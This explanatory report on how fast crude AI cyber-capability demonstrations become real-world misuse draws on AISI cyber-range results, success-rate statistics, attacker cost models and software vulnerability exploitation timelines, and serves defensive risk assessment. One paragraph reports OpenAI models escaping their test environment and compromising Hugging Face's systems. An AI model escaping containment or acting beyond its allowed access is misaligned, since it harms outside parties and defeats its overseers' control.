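# How Quickly Crude AI Capability Demonstrations Become Real-World Threats

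## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Dangerous-capability evaluations are tests in which researchers try to get an AI system to do something harmful under controlled conditions, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. Developers and governments run them to learn what a model could do for a criminal, a terrorist or a hostile state. Often the model fails on most attempts and needs a lot of help or computing power when it succeeds. Someone then has to judge how long defenders have before people outside the laboratory can do the same thing reliably, which could be weeks, months or years.

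In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results of this kind in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A recent version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. It also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done at all. The networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the models already had access to them at the start. AISI acknowledged that the results do not show how well the models would perform against defended, real-world systems.

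A result like GPT-5.5's is a *crude demonstration*, meaning an evaluation or experiment in which an AI system shows a dangerous capability unreliably, at high cost or only under easy conditions. The evaluator fears *reliable misuse*, meaning repeated harmful use by people outside the laboratory, at a success rate and cost that make it worthwhile for them. No fixed percentage separates the two, because a fraudster who can send ten thousand messages for almost nothing can tolerate a success rate that would be useless to a spy with one chance at a guarded target.

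Some events fit neither description. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the incident as a case of both dangerous capability and loss of control. Because the models compromised real systems, the incident is stronger evidence of capability than any simulation. But no outsider had directed the models to attack Hugging Face, and the incident provides little evidence of what criminals can obtain or would choose to use.

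### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts the evidence about malicious use into three stages, using X for an AI system and Y for a particular harmful use.

At the *plausibility* stage, researchers ask, in Goldstein and Sastry's words, "Can X do Y just once?" They usually test this by red-teaming, in which testers play the part of an adversary. Goldstein and Sastry would count Y as plausible even if the system only comes close, because better prompts, added tools or further training might help it succeed. A failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may not have found the prompt or tool that would have brought out the capability.

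*Performance* covers how well, reliably, cheaply and easily X does Y, and whether X improves on what a bad actor already has. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, experiments and cost models. Realistic tests are difficult because researchers can't ethically, for example, give a propaganda agency a new model and observe how the agency uses it.

*Observed use* is evidence that people actually use X for Y. It comes from companies monitoring their own services, from journalists and other investigators, and from incident databases. Of the three kinds of evidence, it is the most direct but also the most skewed, because competent attackers try to avoid detection. It can still show that expectations were wrong. Goldstein and Sastry recall that US government analysts in the 1980s worried that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged was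 criminals using encryption to hide.

An example from biology shows how much the findings can differ. A 2023 preprint, which drew attention from policymakers and the press, described an exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens with pandemic potential and give instructions for producing them. The exercise showed that a chatbot could produce such an answer, but not that an attacker would gain anything from it, because nobody had compared the chatbot with an ordinary search engine. If a search turns up the same material, the chatbot adds very little. Later studies did make the comparison, and Goldstein and Sastry consider their results less clear-cut.

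A good comparison can still measure a task that isn't the main obstacle. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multistage physical work, so writing the protocol was evidently not the main obstacle.

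GPT-5.5's 3 successes in 10 therefore establish plausibility for an undefended network and provide some initial evidence about performance, but they provide none about observed use. Goldstein and Sastry warn against treating the stages as a strict sequence, since a report of real misuse may lead researchers to go back and red-team something they had never thought to try. The framework covers only the likelihood of harm. Severity is a separate assessment, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Goldstein's research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its summary.

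### Reliability, access and adoption

The framework sorts evidence but doesn't estimate when a threat will arrive. For that, it helps to divide the time between a crude demonstration and reliable misuse into three parts: the time until the capability works well enough and cheaply enough, the time until attackers can get it (the *access lag*), and the time until attackers who have it use it in earnest (the *adoption lag*).

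Reliability can improve without anyone announcing a new model. The version of Mythos Preview that finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts was a later checkpoint (saved version) of a model AISI had already tested and written up. Some of a model's apparent weakness also comes from the test's limits. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) and thought a higher limit would probably have raised the scores.

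Access differs from one attacker to the next. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the moment at which a given group can first use an adequate substitute for a restricted AI system. The group might build its own, steal the model, copy its behaviour by training on its outputs, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a competitor to release something similar. Whichever route finishes first sets the date:

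T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

If each route has a constant chance per year of succeeding, independent of the others, the rates add up to a total λ, and the expected wait is 1/λ. Commey's baseline gives sophisticated adversaries a rate of 0.95 a year, for an expected wait of about 1.05 years, and ordinary defenders a rate of 0.70, for a wait of about 1.43 years. These rates are assumptions chosen to run the model, not measurements, but they illustrate how a restriction can delay defenders longer than attackers, a difference that a single "release date" hides.

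Commey also separates having a model from being able to use it. A group may download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the day of release and still need months to find the hardware and learn to run them.

Technical evaluators have the least evidence about adoption. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that attackers adopt a tool when it cuts their costs, lets them hit more targets, requires little skill or evades defences. A tool can seem to do all of these things and still not be adopted quickly, as was the case with AI-written phishing up to early 2025. Adoption therefore needs its own estimate, and some tools may never be adopted.

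It would be convenient to estimate the three parts and add them up. That works only if each part has to wait for the one before. In Commey's model, tasks that must follow one another add their durations, while prerequisites that proceed side by side are all complete when the slowest one is. Write r, a and d for the time that reliability, access and adoption would each take. The total wait W then lies between two limits:

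max(r, a, d) ≤ W ≤ r + a + d

The sum on the right is the longest case. An evaluator who simply adds the terms will tend to overestimate how much time defenders have, because the delays overlap in real cases. If the demonstration used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, then a is close to zero. Criminals may already be using an older model for part of the job, so that switching to a better one takes them an afternoon. They can also make a mediocre model more reliable by building better tools around it. However, the model attackers can reach may be weaker than the one tested. It then has to become reliable in its own right, and the tested model's progress is a poor guide to when that will happen.

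### The life of a software vulnerability

An evaluator needs past cases to estimate r, a and d, but earlier AI demonstrations provide only a short and uneven record. Computer security has a much longer one. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent, and an *exploit* is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of it. Researchers have been modelling the life of vulnerabilities as a series of dated events for more than two decades.

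In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) collected those dates from public, machine-readable sources for 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. The table lists the main events and, for each, the share of the 3,758 vulnerabilities for which they found a date.

| Event | What happens | Share with a date |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone finds the flaw | 9.6% |
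| Report | The finder tells the software's maker | 0% |
| Disclosure | The flaw becomes public, usually with a CVE number, its standard public identifier | 98.1% |
| Proof of concept | Someone publishes an exploit showing that the flaw is usable | 36.4% |
| Exploitation | Attackers use the flaw on systems whose owners have not agreed to it | 99.9% |
| Patch | The maker or a distributor issues a fix | 15.7% |

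The events do not always come in this order. Attackers exploit a *zero-day* when they act before disclosure or before a patch exists, and an *n-day* when they act afterwards. The *time to exploit* is the time from a stated starting event, usually disclosure or the patch, to the first known exploitation. It is negative when exploitation came first. Measured values range from below zero to several years.

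CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, distinguishes a proof of concept from a real attack. Its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives the rules for a government catalog of flaws that attackers have used. To count a flaw as exploited, CISA requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts and attacks on decoy machines also count, but publishing a proof of concept does not. CISA accepts that a public proof of concept can make exploitation more likely, but cautions that it does not mean exploitation has happened or will happen.

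*Exploitation*, a reference page from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines a scale with three values: none, public proof of concept, and active. "Public proof of concept" corresponds roughly to plausibility and "active" to observed use. The scale has no value for performance, and CERT/CC offers it as a description of the present, not as a forecast.

Vulnerabilities are the best-documented comparison because there are many cases and each is individually identified. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy worked from a database of 418,263 CVE records, so an analyst can count the flaws with no known exploitation as well as the notorious ones. Less than 1% of the recorded flaws have evidence of exploitation. No register of AI demonstrations is nearly as extensive.

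The dates are less reliable than the counts. Most of the exploitation dates are the day a catalog listed the flaw, and 1,041 of them fall on days when a catalog was working through a backlog. CISA's catalog listed 287 flaws on its first day, in November 2021. The attacks had begun earlier, often by years. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also found that 40% of the "exploitation" dates in their first measurement were the dates on which someone had published an exploit, so they had counted demonstrations as attacks. Anyone studying AI misuse should watch for this error, since even specialists with structured data made it.

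### Where the comparison bends

People arguing about AI have compared it to software security for years. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, it called the policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two master's students then built and published a copy, and one of them objected that the customary delay in software security is about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think both sides applied software security norms to AI too readily.

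Shevlane and Dafoe's main reason is that software flaws are easier to fix than the human habits that many misuses of AI exploit. A software maker can often release a patch within weeks that removes the flaw entirely and reaches users through automatic updates. They cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no software update can change.

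The contrast is less stark when the AI system's capability is hacking. The software's maker can patch each vulnerability the system finds, but the system can still find others. Commey points out that a company hosting a model on its own computers can monitor users and withdraw access, which is the closest AI equivalent to a patch, but nobody can recall the copies once the model's weights are public.

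A vulnerability also stays the same flaw for as long as it exists, whereas an AI capability is general and keeps changing. The next model may succeed at the task more often, and may do related tasks that nobody tested. Meanwhile, the level of skill in the original demonstration gets steadily cheaper to reproduce, and the software record has no equivalent of that fall in cost. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* bases a policy argument on it. The paper describes the period between the most advanced models gaining a capability and everyone having it as an "adaptation buffer", which defenders can use but cannot extend for ever.

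Exploitation times are therefore a poor guide to how fast an AI capability becomes reliable. They are a better guide to adoption, meaning how quickly attackers act on a technique once it is available to them, partly because some of the attackers will be the same people. But a patch gives attackers a reason to hurry, because targets disappear as owners install it, and attackers with a new AI capability may face no such deadline.

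## Measuring how reliable the demonstrated capability is

Before estimating when a capability will become reliable, an evaluator has to know how reliable it is now. A success rate applies to one task, attempted with a particular budget and amount of help. It can change a great deal under different conditions, so the evaluator should record the conditions used before forecasting.

### What to record

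Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test to date, is a *cyber range*, a simulated network for practising attacks and defence. It imitates the systems of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both of the OpenAI models named in its title succeeded each time a run was able to finish. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the technical report that most of the entries below are based on.

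| What to record | Why it matters | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Task and definition of success | A narrow goal is easier than a damaging attack | Gain administrative control of the research part of the network |
| Attempts and successes | A few attempts leave wide uncertainty | 12 successes in 12 attempts |
| Cost per success | It limits who can afford the capability | Median of $168 |
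| Human help | Attackers may lack the helper's expertise | None after the initial objective |
| Computing budget | More computing often raises the rate | Median of 73.1 million tokens over 15.4 hours |
| Elicitation (effort to get the model's best performance) | Weak elicitation understates the capability | Better tools, a bigger budget or a human partner could improve the result |
| Safeguards | Public versions may refuse or limit help | Off |
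| Starting position | Getting in may be the hardest part | No login credentials, but more access than AISI intended |
| Defences | An unguarded target is easier | Automated protection, with nobody monitoring or responding |

Typical runs are more informative than the best one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

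The token budget can affect measured reliability as much as the model does. AISI limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens each, which keeps scores comparable over the years. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest of these tasks. Without it, the model also succeeded on every attempt at the sixth. Someone who saw only the capped score could have attributed the failures on that task to the model's ability rather than to the token limit.

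When some attempts fail, the successful ones have to pay for them:

cost per success = average cost per attempt ÷ success rate

An attack that costs $100 per attempt and works 30% of the time costs about $333 per success, not counting preparation. In a separate experiment, AISI found that one model could discover a five-step attack path for under £150 in tokens, while the whole project used just under £1,000 in tokens. An attacker repeating a known procedure would pay closer to £150, and one starting from nothing would pay closer to £1,000.

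Evaluators also need to distinguish a model's average success rate from the number of tasks it solved at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* uses both measures. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. On a separate set of tests against real software and hardware, its average success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, and it solved none in the top category. The two sets are too different to compare directly, but the two measures can differ widely even on the same tasks. A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt would solve about 18 of 22 challenges at least once if it had five attempts at each. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, solving a task at least once is evidence of plausibility, while the average rate is evidence of performance.

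### What ten attempts can establish

Take GPT-5.5's 3 successes in 10 on the 32-step network attack, which AISI calls The Last Ones. The model's true rate, meaning the share it would complete over a very large number of attempts under the same conditions, could be well above or below 30%. A standard way to express the uncertainty is Wilson's 95% interval. With n attempts, an observed rate p and z = 1.96, its limits are:

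[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.3 and n = 10, the limits are about 11% and 60%. The table applies the same formula to other results.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 (GPT-5.5, The Last Ones) | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview, The Last Ones) | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy) | 100% | 76% to 100% |
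| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |

Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, but the two intervals overlap considerably. Fisher's exact test, a common check for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.37, so two equally capable models could easily have produced the same gap. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a range that every earlier model had failed, are better evidence of progress.

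Ten consecutive failures don't rule out a substantial success rate. A model with a true success rate of 25% would fail ten times in a row with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%. Ruling out a true rate above 5%, with 95% confidence, takes about 60 consecutive failures. Even a low success rate matters if an attacker can make hundreds of attempts.

The intervals account only for luck, not for weak prompts, a tight budget or an unrepresentative target. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy could be partly due to elicitation, since AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Repeating the same weak setup more times would narrow the interval around an estimate that is too low.

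### Four hundred runs against one target

Published studies of AI attackers typically use between one and ten runs per model, according to a survey cited in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026). Erdem objects that researchers then treat those few runs as representative of the model. To see how much results vary, Erdem had four models attack the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times each, over 60 hours in March 2026, using the same prompt and control program throughout. The server offered three services, each with a known weakness, and a run was a full success if the model exploited all three within 25 steps.

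| Model | All three services | One or two | None | 95% interval for full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 7 | 8 | 77% to 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 8 | 31 | 51% to 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 44 | 0 | 46% to 65% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 54 | 21 | 18% to 34% |

These results support Erdem's complaint about small studies. If GPT-4o-mini's true success rate was 56%, a ten-run study would have produced between three and eight successes about 95% of the time, so a reader could have concluded that the attack usually failed or that it usually worked. Ten runs would still have distinguished Gemini from Qwen almost every time, because their success rates are so far apart. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target, and closer to 100 for detecting moderate differences. Even with 30 runs, an observed rate of 50% has a 95% confidence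 interval of about 33% to 67%.

The models' ranking depends on how success is defined. GPT-4o-mini came third on full successes, but it was the only model to exploit at least one service in every run. For an attacker who needs only one way in, it was the most reliable of the four. It also varied its behaviour the most, going through the stages of the attack in 98 different sequences over 100 runs, compared with 48 for Gemini. A model can therefore succeed fairly often without following a fixed pattern that defenders could look for.

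Claude's 61% rate of full success is a poor measure of its reliability, because a capacity problem at Anthropic interrupted 42 of its 100 runs with errors, and Erdem's control program did not retry after such errors. All 58 uninterrupted runs ended in full success, compared with only 3 of the interrupted ones. The 61% mostly reflects the state of Anthropic's service over seven hours, and an attacker could have waited for the problem to pass. An earlier draft of the study classified the errors as refusals and reported that Claude refused in 42% of runs. Erdem corrected this after checking the logs, and now recommends recording whether each run failed and why.

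The other failures had different causes. In most of its unsuccessful runs, 52 in all, Qwen marked the attack complete before it had exploited everything. GPT-4o-mini ran out of steps 23 times. Better supervision might fix the first problem and a higher step limit the second, so two models with similar failure rates can need very different amounts of work to become reliable.

The percentages don't apply to other situations. Erdem used one prompt and one target with simple weaknesses, and the control program pushed models to continue when they stalled. Claude also ran at a higher randomness setting than the others by mistake. All four models are far behind the best available in December 2026. The study remains useful because it measures how much the same model's results vary when almost nothing else changes.

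### The effect of an undefended target

Unlike AISI's earlier, weakly defended ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route for the model to find. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its architecture. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the UK's AI minister said no model had been expected to solve it until 2027.

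AISI reported several limits that make Zero Energy easier than a real network. Nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them, so the test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access. One of the standard Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. An error in the setup also let the models reach internal systems without having to break into them first. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that the models had in effect started with a foothold inside the network. The next version will separately test starting from outside and inside the network.

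Other limits of the test could make the models look less capable than they are. AISI did not give them a human partner, and it thinks better tools or larger budgets could improve the results. The network's small size could have made the attack harder or easier, since there were fewer ways in but also less to search through. AISI describes the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for simulations of this kind, but AISI did not test the models against a company with a security team, so the findings do not set a lower limit on their success there.

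In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested how active defence affects an AI attacker's success. They ran the attacker on several simulated networks, first alone and then against AI agents that tightened security settings, watched for intrusions and responded to them. The attacker achieved between 41% and 100% of its objectives without defenders, depending on the network, and between 0% and 55% against the more effective defences. On a 16-machine network modelled on a military intelligence exercise, it went from capturing every machine to capturing none. On a business network, it captured 45% fewer machines and progressed at a third of its earlier speed.

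Adding a defender did not always reduce the number of machines captured. On the same business network, a smaller defending model spotted the attacker ten times sooner than the larger one had, but then made serious mistakes, including locking itself out. The attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. The researchers work for companies that sell security products and training, including the smaller model, so they have an interest in showing that AI defence works. Their defenders also made the networks harder to break into during the attack, so the results don't isolate the effect of being watched.

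The effect of defenders ranges from nothing to complete prevention, so evaluators can't estimate the success rate against defended targets by applying a standard discount to the undefended rate. If they care about defended targets, they have to repeat the test with defenders present.

### Repeated attempts

Attackers can often try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

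1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At a 30% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, in five attempts and about 96% in nine. Uncertainty in the 30% rate carries over to these figures. If the true rate is 11%, the chance in five attempts is only 44%, and if it is 60%, the chance is 99%.

Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. They were clearly not independent during the outage in Erdem's study. About 8% of all calls to Claude returned an error, but once one call had failed, the next logged step was another failure about 88% of the time. Claude succeeded against one of the three services in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50. Five attempts made in quick succession during the outage would have been little more useful than one.

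Using the average success rate in the simple formula also overstates what repeated attempts achieve against a single target when the rate varies between targets. Suppose 30% of a large group of networks share a weakness that lets a model break in on every attempt, and the model never breaks into the rest. Its average success rate is 30%, but five attempts against one randomly chosen network still have only a 30% chance of success, because every attempt on that network has the same result. If instead half the networks have a 60% success rate and the other half 0%, the average is again 30%, and five attempts against one randomly chosen network have about a 49% chance of success.

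This is also a reason for caution about GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes. They are strong evidence that it can reliably solve Zero Energy, but much less evidence about how many other networks it could break into, because all 12 were on one network with one setup error. AISI would have learned more about that from a single attempt at each of 12 different networks.

Repeated attempts can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. An attacker may learn from a failure, give the model more computing time or switch to a newer version. An evaluator can check for this by recording results in order and seeing whether the success rate rises or falls from one attempt to the next.

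### When unreliability protects

Suppose that a successful attack is worth V to the attacker, that each attempt costs c, and that a failure brings a further loss L, such as arrest, exposure or the waste of scarce material. An attempt is worth making, on average, if pV is greater than c + (1 − p)L. Rearranged, the success rate has to exceed:

(c + L) ÷ (V + L)

The fraudster and the spy mentioned earlier can need very different success rates to break even, as some invented figures show. If the fraudster pays one cent per message, gains $500 from each victim and loses nothing else by failing, one success in 50,000 messages is enough. If the spy would gain $1 million from success and lose as much from being exposed by a failure, the spy needs a success rate just over 50%, even when attempts cost almost nothing.

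Detection limits the number of attempts as well as their value. Let q be the chance that a failed attempt alerts the defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability:

p ÷ [p + (1 − p)q]

With p at 30%, the attacker eventually gets in 81% of the time if a tenth of failures lead to a shutout, 46% if half of them do, and 30% if all of them do. A company can therefore reduce the risk from a clumsy AI attacker by noticing its failures and shutting it out, without making any single attempt harder. If nobody reads the alerts, q is zero, and in this model an attacker with unlimited attempts always succeeds eventually.

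Good detection protects a single network better than it protects a whole country. If attackers try 1,000 networks once each, with a 1% success rate, they can expect to break into about ten, even if every failure locks them out of that network permanently. Unreliability is therefore poor protection when attempts take little effort and there are many suitable targets.

Attackers also benefit when success is easy to check. Someone breaking into a computer usually knows at once whether an attempt worked, and can discard failures with little loss. A program can often do the checking, which would catch the kind of mistake Qwen made when it stopped early. In laboratory biology, a failed step can take days or weeks to detect and may use up material that is hard to replace. The same 30% success rate would slow that work far more than hacking.

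## How long software vulnerabilities take to be exploited

A success rate measures how well an AI capability works, but not how soon anyone will use it. Software vulnerabilities have a long record of how soon attackers act, though the published figures differ widely. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, estimates a mean time to exploit of minus 7 days. In the same year, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reported a median of 298 days. Both figures can be right because the researchers used different start and end events and counted different vulnerabilities.

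### The main measurements

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy recount a 2012 study in which Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched activity records from 11 million computers for attacks that began before the exploited flaw was disclosed. Bilge and Dumitraş found 18 vulnerabilities that had been attacked for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure. The study covered only these attacks, known as zero-days, so it shows how long attackers can exploit a flaw before it is disclosed, but not how quickly they react to a disclosed one.

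*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the American research institute RAND, studied the same secret period using records of more than 200 zero-day exploits. It estimated that these exploits last an average of 6.9 years after someone first finds the flaw. It also found that professionals took a median of only 22 days to write a working exploit, which is the closest figure in this literature to the time between knowing about a weakness and having a working tool.

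Allen Householder and colleagues (2020) instead timed the publication of exploit code. They found public code for 3,164 of 75,807 vulnerabilities, or about 4%.

Mandiant's figures are probably the most quoted. The company measures the mean time from the release of a patch to the first known exploitation, so a negative figure means that exploitation came first on average. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* reports a mean of 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and 5 days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports minus 1 day for 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days for 2025.

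The Zero Day Clock, a public website, shows an even steeper fall. It matches vulnerabilities with the first public exploit from any of ten sources. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reproduces the site's data as of 1 July 2026. The median time from disclosure to exploit fell from 771 days for vulnerabilities disclosed in 2018 to 68 for 2021, 5.3 for 2023 and zero for 2025. Like Householder's figures, these mostly measure when an exploit appears. The 2025 median is exactly zero partly because of rounding, since an exploit that appears on the day of disclosure counts as zero days.

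Security companies can also directly measure when attacks reach the machines they protect. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited vulnerabilities between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attackers first targeted 36% of them within a day of publication, 27% after two to seven days, 22% after eight to thirty days, and about 15% later. The first-week total is therefore 63%. Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports a similar first-week figure, 71%, from another company, Rapid7.

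The shortest times come from the security company CrowdStrike, which found in November 2026 that 91% of one group of vulnerabilities came under attack within 48 hours of a proof of concept being published. The quickest attack came 35 minutes after publication.

| Measurement | Clock starts | Clock stops | Vulnerabilities counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012 | First attack found | Disclosure | 18 zero-days | Mean 312 days |
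| RAND, 2017 | First discovery | Public disclosure | Over 200 with a zero-day exploit | Mean 6.9 years |
| Householder and colleagues, 2020 | Disclosure | First public exploit | 3,164 with public exploit code | Median 2 days, mean 91 days |
| Mandiant, 2018 to 2025 | Patch | First known exploitation | Exploited flaws (138 for 2023) | Mean 63 days, falling to −7 |
| Zero Day Clock, 2018 to 2026 | Disclosure | First public exploit | 3,549 flaws matched with an exploit | Median 771 days, falling to 0 |
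| CrowdSec, 2024 to 2026 | Publication | First attack on its network | 332 exploited flaws | 63% within a week |
| CrowdStrike, 2026 | Public proof of concept | First attack | Exploited flaws with a public proof of concept | 91% within 48 hours |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026 | Disclosure | First dated evidence of exploitation | 2,389 where the evidence came later | Median 298 days |

No row in the table covers all vulnerabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, comes closest, but its main result is the share of vulnerabilities exploited, not how long exploitation took. It draws on disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. Google had seen attackers exploit 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431, as Markovic (2026) reported in *The vulnerabilities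 AI finds are the ones attackers want*.

### What the 91% describes

Journalists have reported CrowdStrike's finding in two incompatible ways. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) says attackers exploited 91% of vulnerabilities with public proof-of-concept code within 48 hours. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) describes the 91% as a share of only the exploited vulnerabilities that had public proofs of concept.

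Only Cerrudo's version is plausible. Householder and colleagues found public exploit code for about 4% of vulnerabilities, and less than 1% of all recorded vulnerabilities have evidence of exploitation. At these rates, about 420 of 10,000 typical vulnerabilities would have public exploit code and about 90 would have been exploited. Even if all 90 were among the 420, attackers would have exploited only 21% of the vulnerabilities with public code. Lagonsin's version would require them to have exploited about 380. The two rates come from different periods and databases, but the gap is far too large for that to change the conclusion.

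Lagonsin's wording implies that publishing a proof of concept makes an attack within two days almost certain. Cerrudo's wording supports only the narrower conclusion that when attackers use a flaw that has public code, they usually start at once. Neither article gives the number of vulnerabilities behind the percentage.

The starting event can vary in the same way. For CrowdStrike's earlier figure of 88% for the first half of 2026, Coker (2026), in *Chinese Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*, counts the 48 hours from disclosure, whereas eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike Investigates FalconFlank Zero-Day as PoC Reaches SYSTEM* counts them from the release of a public proof of concept. Exploit code sometimes appears months after disclosure, so an attack two days after the code's release could come half a year after disclosure.

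### Where the 298 days come from

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's median covers the 2,389 vulnerabilities where evidence of exploitation clearly came after disclosure. For a quarter of these, the evidence came within 28 days of disclosure, and for another quarter it took at least 3.6 years.

Batch imports do not explain this median, because the researchers had already set aside exploitation dates that fell on days with large imports. On 19 June 2026, for example, the database they used recorded 2,523 entries from one catalog.

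Missing patch dates do not explain it either, because the interval starts at disclosure. But they do prevent anyone from checking Mandiant's series against the Luxembourg data. Mandiant measures from the patch date, and the Luxembourg data have too few dated patches, mostly from Red Hat and Microsoft, for a comparison.

Leaving out the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before disclosure raises the median somewhat. There were 69 of these, and up to 257 others for which the researchers could not tell whether exploitation came before or after disclosure. Counting all 326 with an interval of zero or less would still give a median of more than 28 days.

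Most of the gap arises because 2,401 of the 3,756 exploitation dates are catalog listing dates. If a maker discloses a flaw on 1 March, attackers use it on 4 March, and a catalog lists it on 24 December, the recorded time to exploit is 298 days instead of three. Another 875 dates are first-hand detections, nearly all by decoy machines. These detections are better evidence, but a decoy installed in 2023 cannot show when a flaw from 2017 was first attacked.

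The measured interval also depends on the age of the vulnerabilities. Mayoral-Vilches analyzed 1,632 records from the European Union's vulnerability database, which also treats the date a flaw was listed in a catalog as the date it was exploited. The median interval was 202 days for flaws published in 2021, 24 days for 2022 and 5 days for 2023. Nearly all the records came from CISA's catalog, so this is hardly independent evidence, but it shows that using listing dates does not always produce long intervals. Catalogs now add many new flaws within days, but the Luxembourg data mix these with flaws that were already old when the catalogs began.

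Estimates of the time from disclosure to exploit publication also differ between databases. Householder and colleagues found a median of 2 days, while Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 610 days where the exploit came after disclosure. The 610-day figure is based on the first exploit in the database's own records, which come largely from one archive and from posts on messaging channels, so it would miss an exploit published earlier elsewhere. It is therefore best read as an upper limit, as is the 298-day figure for the start of exploitation.

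### How an average can mislead

Measuring time to exploit only among exploited vulnerabilities makes the typical vulnerability look much more dangerous than it is. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 vulnerabilities for a year, and attackers exploit five of them, after 0, 1, 2, 10 and 300 days. The median time to exploit for those five is 2 days, but a randomly chosen vulnerability has only a 3 in 1,000 chance of being exploited within 2 days. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), a Microsoft study, finds that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of vulnerabilities.

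A few slow cases can also make the mean much longer than the typical interval. If nine exploits appear after 2 days and a tenth after 892, the median is 2 days and the mean is 91. Householder and colleagues reported the same median and mean, although their actual data were more varied.

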